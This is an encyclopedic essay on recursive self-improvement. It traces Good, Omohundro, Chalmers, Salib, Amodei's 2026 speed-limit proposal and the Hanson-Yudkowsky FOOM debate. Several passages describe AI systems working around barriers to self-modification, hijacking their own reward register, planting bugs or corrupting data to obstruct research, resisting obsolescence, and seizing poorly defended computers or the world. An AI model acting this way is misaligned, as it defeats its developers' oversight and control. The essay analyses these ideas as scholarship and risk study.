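# The drive to self-improve and the intelligence explosion: from I. J. Good to the FOOM debate

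## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the drive to self-improve

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level through recursive self-improvement. A system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 paper. Some forty years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any machine that pursues a goal has a reason to make itself more capable. Much of the later dispute is about whether these two arguments hold and how far they apply.

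### Good's argument

Good, who died in 2009, was a Cambridge mathematician and a strong chess player. During the Second World War he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, much of the time as chief statistician to Alan Turing, and the two discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat traces the 1965 paper to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Good came to think that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine, and two years later he gave the first of the talks that he developed into the paper.

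Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mainly concerned with how the brain works and how a machine might copy it. The argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
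3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at machine design. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step and on the assumption that somebody can build the first such machine.

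Good was optimistic about that assumption. In 1962 he described starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In the 1965 paper he answered a colleague who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

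Later writers tend to drop two parts of Good's paper, as Barrat points out. One is its first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was writing during the Cold War, and Barrat takes him to have believed that humanity needed better-than-human thinking to get past its problems. The other is the condition that the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* prints the passage in full, along with Good's next remark, that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made the point.

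Good had already considered the need for such a condition in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that the explosion might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He became more pessimistic with age. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

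### The forecast

Good also put dates on his idea, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the explosion and put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or roughly $500 million within a factor of ten either way. In his more cautious 1965 paper, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

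No such machine had been built by the end of the century, or by 2004, when the last of his predicted ranges ended. Others were optimistic too. Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts expected human-level machines in the medium term. The missed dates count against Good's sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, and against the cheap step from human ability to ultraintelligence that he thought fairly probable. They are not evidence against his conditional claim about what happens once the machine exists. One of his technical guesses was more accurate than his dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and artificial neural networks are the basis of today's leading AI systems.

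### What the argument leaves open

Good's third step is only that the machine *could* design a better one. In his 1959 report people decide whether it does, since the machine "can be put to work" on designing its successor. Nothing in the argument gives the machine a reason of its own to do so. Good also wrote of machines that design other machines, whereas later accounts often describe one machine reworking itself. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise him as proposing that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then spot still further opportunities for improvement. The two versions have much the same implications for the growth of intelligence, but they differ on motive, because a machine might have a reason to improve itself and none to build a rival.

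Good's argument also doesn't specify how much each generation of machines improves on the one before. If each gain is half as large as the last, improvement never stops, but the total can never exceed twice the first gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2). If each generation is instead ten per cent better than its predecessor, capability grows without limit, and after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as at the start. Both series satisfy Good's premise that each machine can design a better one, but only the second looks like an explosion, and even then its speed depends on how long each generation takes. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about proportion, which the philosopher David Chalmers later stated explicitly as the proportionality thesis.

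Princeton CITP (2018), the blog of Princeton University's technology-policy centre, argued this point from chess, where additional computing resources bring less and less extra playing strength. Its author found it very plausible that machine design behaves the same way, and concluded that this possibility alone casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The post offers an analogy and an expert's judgement, but no measurement of machine design. That is enough to counter a claim of certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely an explosion is.

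The definition also has a smaller gap. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever, but large teams design computers, and each team draws on the work of many others. A machine somewhat better than the best individual engineer might still be slower at designing computers than the whole industry that produced it. Good's requirement that the machine "far surpass" any person partly closes this gap, but he didn't specify how far the machine must surpass them.

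### Omohundro's argument for a drive

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) is about the motive missing from Good's argument. It appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build self-improving software, and he started from Good's intelligence explosion in his public talks. When he quoted Good's paragraph in those talks, he left out the condition that the machine be docile. His favourite example was a chess program, which he chose because it seems harmless. Its goal is to win as many games as possible over its whole future.

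The fullest short version of the reasoning is in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve that goal best. The chess program compares possible actions by the number of wins it expects from each.
2. Once the system is powerful enough, changing its own software or hardware is one of those actions. For the chess program, "improve the search algorithm" goes into the same comparison as "start the next game".
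3. A good move helps to win one game, while a better search algorithm helps in every game afterwards. A lasting improvement pays off over the system's entire future.
4. None of this depends on chess, or on whether the system is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Almost any goal therefore gives a system that can change itself a reason to improve.

In the terms Omohundro borrowed from economics, the system maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that ranks possible futures, here the count of games won. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the futures it might lead to, each multiplied by that future's probability. Suppose the program plays ten games a day, wins half of them and has 100 days left to run. If it starts playing at once, its expected total is 500 wins. If it first spends ten days improving its search algorithm, and this raises its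 win rate to 60 per cent, its expected total is 540 wins in the remaining 90 days.

With only 30 days left, the result reverses, with 150 wins from playing at once and 120 from improving first. In general, when *T* days remain, an improvement that takes *c* days and raises the win rate from *p* to *q* is worthwhile if (*T* − *c*)*q* is greater than *Tp*. In the example, the break-even point is 60 days. The longer the period a goal covers, the smaller an improvement can be and still justify the time it takes, so the argument is strongest for open-ended goals and very weak for tasks that end within hours.

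In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro described a system that divides its resources between running its code and working out how to run it better. He argued that thinking about thinking "bottoms out", because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further deliberation. The drive therefore implies that a machine would improve itself only as long as doing so served its goal better than anything else it could do.

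Few real programs weigh expected utilities, so the first step may seem to assume too much. Omohundro replied that a system that falls short of this standard wastes resources by its own measure. If the chess program preferred opening A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could use up its clock switching among them. A system able to inspect itself would have an incentive to find and remove such faults, so self-improvement would push very different designs towards the same economic pattern. This argument assumes that the system has enough of a goal, and enough foresight, to count the waste as a loss.

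#### What "drive" means

Omohundro's abstract defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition doesn't require feelings, though his talks are full of machines that "want" things and "feel" pressure. Drives follow from a system's goal and the facts about what helps to achieve it, so nobody has to program them in. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates the definition in nearly the same terms and classes drives as instrumental subgoals, which a system adopts because they help with something else. The chess program, for example, would have a reason to improve its search only if better search helped it win more games.

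In Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), explicit top-level goals can override a drive, though at an economic cost to the system. But Omohundro argued in the conference talk that an intelligent system would treat barriers around its code, or even a built-in revulsion at changing it, as just problems to solve. It might build a second program to do what it could not do itself, or run improved code in a layer on top of its own. The two positions are compatible because a ban on editing source code closes one route to more wins but does not make those wins less valuable, so other routes remain attractive. To remove the pressure, a designer would have to change what the goal rewards.

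#### Changes that harm the goal

Omohundro warned that a change to a system's own code can alter its goal as well as its ability. Judged by the present goal, such an alteration is a disaster that lasts as long as the improvement would have. If the rewritten chess program no longer aimed to win, its faster search would produce no wins. In the example above, the ten days of work are worthwhile only if the chance of such an accident is below about seven per cent, because a greater risk reduces the expected 540 wins to fewer than the 500 available without any change.

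Omohundro concluded that a capable system would deliberate carefully before modifying itself, and would first try to understand its own workings and make its goals explicit. Which modification is best depends on how the designer has written the goal. If the chess program's utility is the number stored in an internal register of games won, its best modification is a routine that increases that number without playing chess. This would gain the program nothing if its utility were the number of games it actually won.

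The argument is a deduction about what would serve a goal, and in 2007 there was nothing to test it on. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that no self-improving systems of the kind he described existed yet, although he knew of at least five groups working on them.

### Three questions

Good and Omohundro leave open three questions on which an intelligence explosion depends. The first is whether a machine *can* improve itself or build a better successor. Good derived this ability from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so the difficulty becomes building the first one. Omohundro assumed the ability. His chess program has a reason to improve its search, but it can act on that reason only if it can write a better search algorithm than the one it has.

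An intelligence explosion also requires that a machine able to improve itself does so. Good relied on people to set the machine to work, while Omohundro held that the machine's own goal would be enough to make it improve itself. Either would suffice for an explosion, but Omohundro's argument matters most where people would prefer that the machine not modify itself.

The last question is whether the gains compound. In the chess program they don't, because better search makes it a better chess player but not a better programmer. The second round of improvement is therefore no easier than the first and may well be harder. If another ten days of work would raise its win rate only from 60 to 62 per cent, the program should stop and play, since the extra work would leave it with 496 further wins instead of 540. Self-improvement becomes recursive only when it makes the system better at improving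 itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph, accordingly treated the explosion as a question of the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again.

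## Chalmers's argument, and whether a machine would choose to improve itself

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph as an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He grades machines at three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

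1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of these periods, so it also means within centuries, roughly. Many advocates expected an explosion much sooner, but Chalmers chose long periods to keep his premises conservative.

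A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to create them. If machines lack the ability to design better machines, the argument is wrong, because a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater.

### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, the result will be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it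 within three decades.

Chalmers's extension premise depends on an "extendible method", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Chalmers replies that emulated brains on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method.

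### The amplification premise

Good's own reasoning comes in at the amplification premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, whether human or machine, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine in the sequence AI₂, AI₃ and so on is the work of the one before it and exceeds its maker by at least δ. The proof is by mathematical induction, in which each case leads to the next:

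1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
2. If AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters it will create AIₙ₊₁.
3. If the sequence continues without end, it reaches AI++.

The second step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. AI₀ was able to build AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. If the thesis holds, the best machine AI₁ can build is better, by at least δ, than the best AI₀ could build. Since AI₀ could build AI₁, AI₁ can build a machine better than itself by at least δ. The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃, and so on up the sequence.

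Chalmers prefers to treat δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes that level in the 49th generation (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107).

The thesis fails if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The combined increase is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ..., which never exceeds about 1.21, a total gain of about 21 per cent. With a slower decline, in which each gain is nine-tenths as large as the last, intelligence still levels off, at about 2.65 times its starting level.

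Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of machines that people can build, and only for enough generations, perhaps 100. A steady gain of about 4.7 per cent per generation is enough for a hundredfold increase over 100 generations.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on in calendar time, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinite version, but Chalmers sees little reason to think human thought is close to the physical limits.

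### The choice of scale

These percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Machines that score 100, 110 and 121 gain 10 per cent each time. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.04 and 2.08, so the percentage gains are small and shrinking, and a hundredfold increase from 100 to 10,000 becomes a doubling from 2 to 4. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. His first answer is to allow only measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence.

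His second answer does without intelligence altogether. It uses two specific capacities:

- *G* is self-amplifying. People can build systems with more of it than they have themselves, and among the systems that follow, one with δ times as much *G* as another can build systems with at least δ times as much *G* as the other can.
- *H* is a capacity that people care about. It need not amplify itself, but it must rise above any given level once *G* is high enough.

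Chalmers suggests programming ability for *G* and some kind of reasoning for *H*. If people can build a programmer 10 per cent better than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent better than itself, and *H* rises along with *G*. At 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase in *G* takes 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, it takes 73.

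The repair replaces a disputed quantity with abilities that people can test one at a time. It still needs a unit of measurement, because "10 per cent better at programming" could refer to speed, error rate or the length of the tasks a machine can finish. Returns might diminish on one of these measures but not another.

### Three kinds of obstacle

In this version, an explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, a correlation between it and other capacities that matter, and systems that use the capacities they have. Chalmers names a kind of obstacle to each. Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself, perhaps because people are near the upper limit of intelligence, can't build anything better than themselves, or would get diminishing returns. If there is a correlation obstacle, programming ability might explode without much effect on science or peacemaking. Manifestation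 obstacles, the defeaters, would stop systems from using their capacities. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and others are motivational.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He responds that Alan Turing and an average person differ fairly little in ability, yet what they design differs as much as a computer and "nothing of importance". This is weak support for the thesis because it compares two designers at one moment, while the argument depends on gains that continue for dozens of generations, after each machine has used up the easier improvements.

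The thesis got little scrutiny at first. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and expressed "mild disappointment" that none had focused on the thesis, though he suspected that his arguments depended largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had come closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definition of the sequence already requires each step to be at least δ. That answers the logical objection, but whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size remains open.

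A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley had proposed a parody that shows the problem with Good's argument. A "superteacher" is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers thought the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Machine design may well differ on both points, but showing that it does requires evidence about machine design.

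### Reasons not to build a successor

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+ or prevent others from building it. AI+ systems might also be disinclined to create successors, either by design or because they were intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests. Omohundro's self-improvement drive answers this worry about the machines, but only while the chance of damage to the goal stays low, below about seven per cent for the chess program.

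The law professor Peter Salib argues that the chance is far higher than that. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people: capable systems can have any goal, most goals make power and resources useful, and it is hard to give a system the goals one intends, a task known as alignment. This argument doesn't depend on the creator being human, so an AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same danger as people who build one.

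An AI that tries to give its successor its own goal may still end up in conflict with it. Salib gives the example of an AI that a factory owner has trained to make paper clips. If its training rewarded only the clips it made itself, a successor with a copy of that reward would compete with it for the same metal. Sharing a single reward between the two doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can learn to value something that merely accompanied reward during training. The original AI might have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers casting and comes to value that.

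Researchers have observed this kind of error, called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys in a training environment where keys were always scarce. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. A system that retrains itself runs the same risk as one that builds a separate successor. Its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can't identify and protect them.

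Salib argues that whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved system with its present goals.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
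| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Holds back until it solves alignment | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Holds back until it is able to improve itself | Low |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects easier abilities to appear first. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading language model when he wrote, could explain the danger but was not yet much good at machine-learning research. He therefore thinks AIs will most likely recognize the danger before they can improve themselves, and improve themselves before they can solve alignment. He predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability,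 "at least if the AIs have any say". He adds that AIs might coordinate a halt better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

### How far the argument reaches

Even if Salib is right about the risk, the decision also depends on the size of the gain. If a successful improvement multiplies what an AI achieves by *g*, and *r* is the chance that the improved system drops the goal and achieves nothing for it, the gamble is worthwhile when (1 − *r*)*g* exceeds 1. For the chess program *g* is 1.08, which is why it can tolerate so little risk. An AI that expected a tenfold gain could accept any risk below 90 per cent. The decision also depends on what happens if the AI doesn't improve itself. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models, and counts this as a reason for AIs to obstruct research on better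 ones. It is equally a reason to gamble, since an AI that expects to be replaced would lose little if the gamble failed.

Some improvements also carry much less risk to the goal. An AI that runs the same program on faster chips, or runs more copies of it, doesn't need retraining. Salib answers that copies may compete if each one's goal refers to itself, that building better hardware could require visible projects such as a chip factory, and that a large change in speed might alter a system's priorities. These are reasons for caution, but they are weaker than his argument about retraining. Copies that share a goal such as "more paper clips in the world" have nothing to compete over, and an AI can use more of the chips that already exist. Chalmers held that such gains in speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++, and imagined a being that achieved in one second what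 the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years.

An AI might also solve alignment for itself, and Salib accepts that it would then lose its reason to hold back. He replies that people would be working on the same problem with about the same ability and might solve it first. That holds only while the AI stays near the human level, and a successor faithful to the AI's goals need not be good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this second point in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, perhaps after learning to read their own parameters or building a successor that is easier to understand, and to correct whatever they consider flaws by their own standards.

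The most damaging reply is that an AI's motives may not matter, because its developers do the improving. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, searching for better network designs, preparing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a machine with every human ability or plans for its own future. As developers automate more of them, each advance speeds up the next, so the improvement is recursive even though no single system improves itself. Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build and add nothing of value.

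Salib allows that people could push AI past the human level themselves, and he excludes narrow tools that help with AI research from his definition of self-improvement. This protects his argument about motive but weakens his forecast. The machines' motives would matter again if the automated researchers had their own goals and could act on them. Salib suggests that such AIs might plant bugs or corrupt data to hold back research.

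Events up to late 2026 fit Drexler's account better than a plateau. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. The amount of code shipped measures output and is weak evidence of how much better the next model will be. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI as advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year.

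None of this refutes Salib's claim about motive, because the plateau he describes depends on AIs having a say in what gets trained, and developers still decide that. A proper test would need a system that could retrain itself, understood the risk to its goals and was free to refuse. So far, though, any reluctance AIs may have has not slowed the field.

### People as the brake

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) proposed laws for the most advanced AI, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under his plan, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. He compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and could lengthen it over time,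 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In Chalmers's terms, such a wait sets a minimum length for each generation. If every machine had to come from the one just before it, 49 generations with a 60-day wait would take at least eight years, however fast the machines became. With a 14-day wait, the minimum would be just under two years. In practice, the older model keeps working while the new one waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, while Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. The exact delays depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research,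 but whatever those assumptions are, the delay is shortened because research continues with an AI only slightly behind the newest.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the speed limit is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that a runaway process might need only six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. He wants development to stop. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

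Chalmers heard the same reasoning in 2010, when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent the creation of AI+. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Competition also limits what one company can do alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

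## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

AI might pass the human level in a race between companies a few months apart, as Amodei describes, or through a single project that improves so quickly that its rivals stop mattering. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which to expect on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, mostly in November and December 2008. They debated again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a selection of the comments and a transcript of the live event.

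"FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local increase in capability, also known as a hard takeoff. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that it would happen inside one system. That system would end up far more intelligent than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, and thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century. Both wanted some people to start working on how to make it friendly. By Hanson's account, their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of FOOM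 objected to the claim that it would be fast, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that it would be local.

### Fizzle or runaway

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. In both, he argued, the optimiser has stayed nearly fixed while its products improved. Natural selection produced cats and brains, but apart from rare innovations such as sex, its products did not change how selection works. People have built up science and technology, and each discovery helps with the next, but their brains are much the same as those of the first farmers.

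An AI that can rewrite its own thinking has no such fixed part. Suppose its programmers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the new version and do its next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared the difference to the one between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, *dy*/*dt* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially.

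Feedback alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that stalled. The first was an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster and can be run on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a fifth as much improvement again, the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. The second was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It solved problems using rules of thumb, which it could also apply to the rules themselves. It became champion of a space-war game without having played a human before, but its changes to itself led to too few further changes, and it stopped improving even with Lenat's help.

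Yudkowsky expected a more capable AI to do the opposite. Under roughly constant selection pressure, the brains of human ancestors seem to have improved at a steady or rising pace, with no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. Roughly constant human brains then produced exponential growth in technology. He argued that if the products of such a process feed back into it, the process should either peter out or explode, because a steady rise at a pace comfortable for people would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

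A simple model shows why a constant doubling time requires a fine balance. Let the rate of improvement be some power of present ability, *dy*/*dt* = *y*^*a*. The doubling time stays constant only if *a* is exactly 1. If *a* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability shoots up until it meets a physical limit. If *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer, but ability keeps growing. With *a* = 1/2, for example, ability that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time and is still rising. The argument therefore makes a constant doubling time look unlikely, but leaves room for a long, gradual climb.

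Yudkowsky did not think that equations like these could describe a real AI, and he made only qualitative predictions. His better reason for doubting a gradual climb was about timescales. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. The gap between what people experience as sudden and as slow covers only a narrow band of the speeds at which a machine might improve, and he saw no reason why the actual speed should fall within it. But there is a reason, at least early on, because as long as people write part of the code, choose the experiments and build the chips, their pace limits the machine's.

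Yudkowsky also expected jumps in an AI's progress. A slow AI might calculate that its planned changes would take fifty years, and then take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. He expected the real FOOM once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

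### Growth as a shared process

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's argument. On this account, a machine can redesign all of itself, which a human brain cannot do, so it should grow faster, and the faster-growing system eventually wins even if it starts behind. Hanson's main objection was that feedback is nothing new. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the result is usually plain exponential growth. A formula can go to infinity if it includes only two of those factors and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns.

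Hanson counted perhaps four rare occasions when growth itself had sped up, starting with animal brains about 600 million years ago. He said that each of the last three had made growth at least 100 times faster. Yudkowsky gave the doubling time of the present economy as sixteen years. Multiplying that by 100 for each step back gives a rough idea of the earlier doubling times.

| Way of life | Began | Doubling time |
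|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million years ago | Very roughly 160,000 years |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | Very roughly 1,600 years |
| Industry | About 200 years ago | About 16 years |
| Hanson's forecast for the next | Probably within a century | A week to a month |

Hanson therefore also expected extraordinarily fast growth, but across the whole world economy. He thought the gains from each jump had spread more evenly than the gains from the one before. The first humans displaced their rivals, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe an advantage, but its early centres needed a large economy around them, and others could imitate what they did. Hanson attributed this increasingly even spread to information leaking more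 easily.

Yudkowsky doubted that such a trend could continue if its causes changed. People thinking at human speed had produced all the growth in the record, so the record could not show what minds a million times faster would do. He also objected to forecasting a doubling time without knowing what the next big innovation would be. He thought a doubling time of a week to a month was far too slow for an AI that rewrote itself, and far too fast for a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. After such drugs, he could imagine the economy doubling every seven years. Hanson answered that he did not claim that every innovation would bring the same rate. His figure was an overall estimate from past trends, and he was unsure which innovations would bring which rates.

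Hanson's broader reply was that new concepts need testing against known cases. Economists had spent decades checking their models of growth against evidence, while Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation had not been tested this way. That is a good reason to give the economists' concepts more weight, but it supports Hanson's forecast less strongly, because the forecast extends a series of three or four events. Hanson himself thought there was between a quarter and a half chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

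In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson estimated how much growth the claim he was rejecting would require. He guessed that an AI's capability would have to double about sixty times for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a rise that might take much longer than a week. He wrote that even a two-year FOOM would be enough for his argument. Sixty doublings would take between sixty weeks and five years at the doubling times Hanson forecast for the world economy, so two years falls within Hanson's range. They disagreed less about speed than about whether one machine could grow that much without the rest of the world.

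### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson made that question concrete with an imaginary company. In *Fund UberTool?*, a firm asks for venture capital to develop a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. When its costs are low enough, it comes out of hiding and takes over most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

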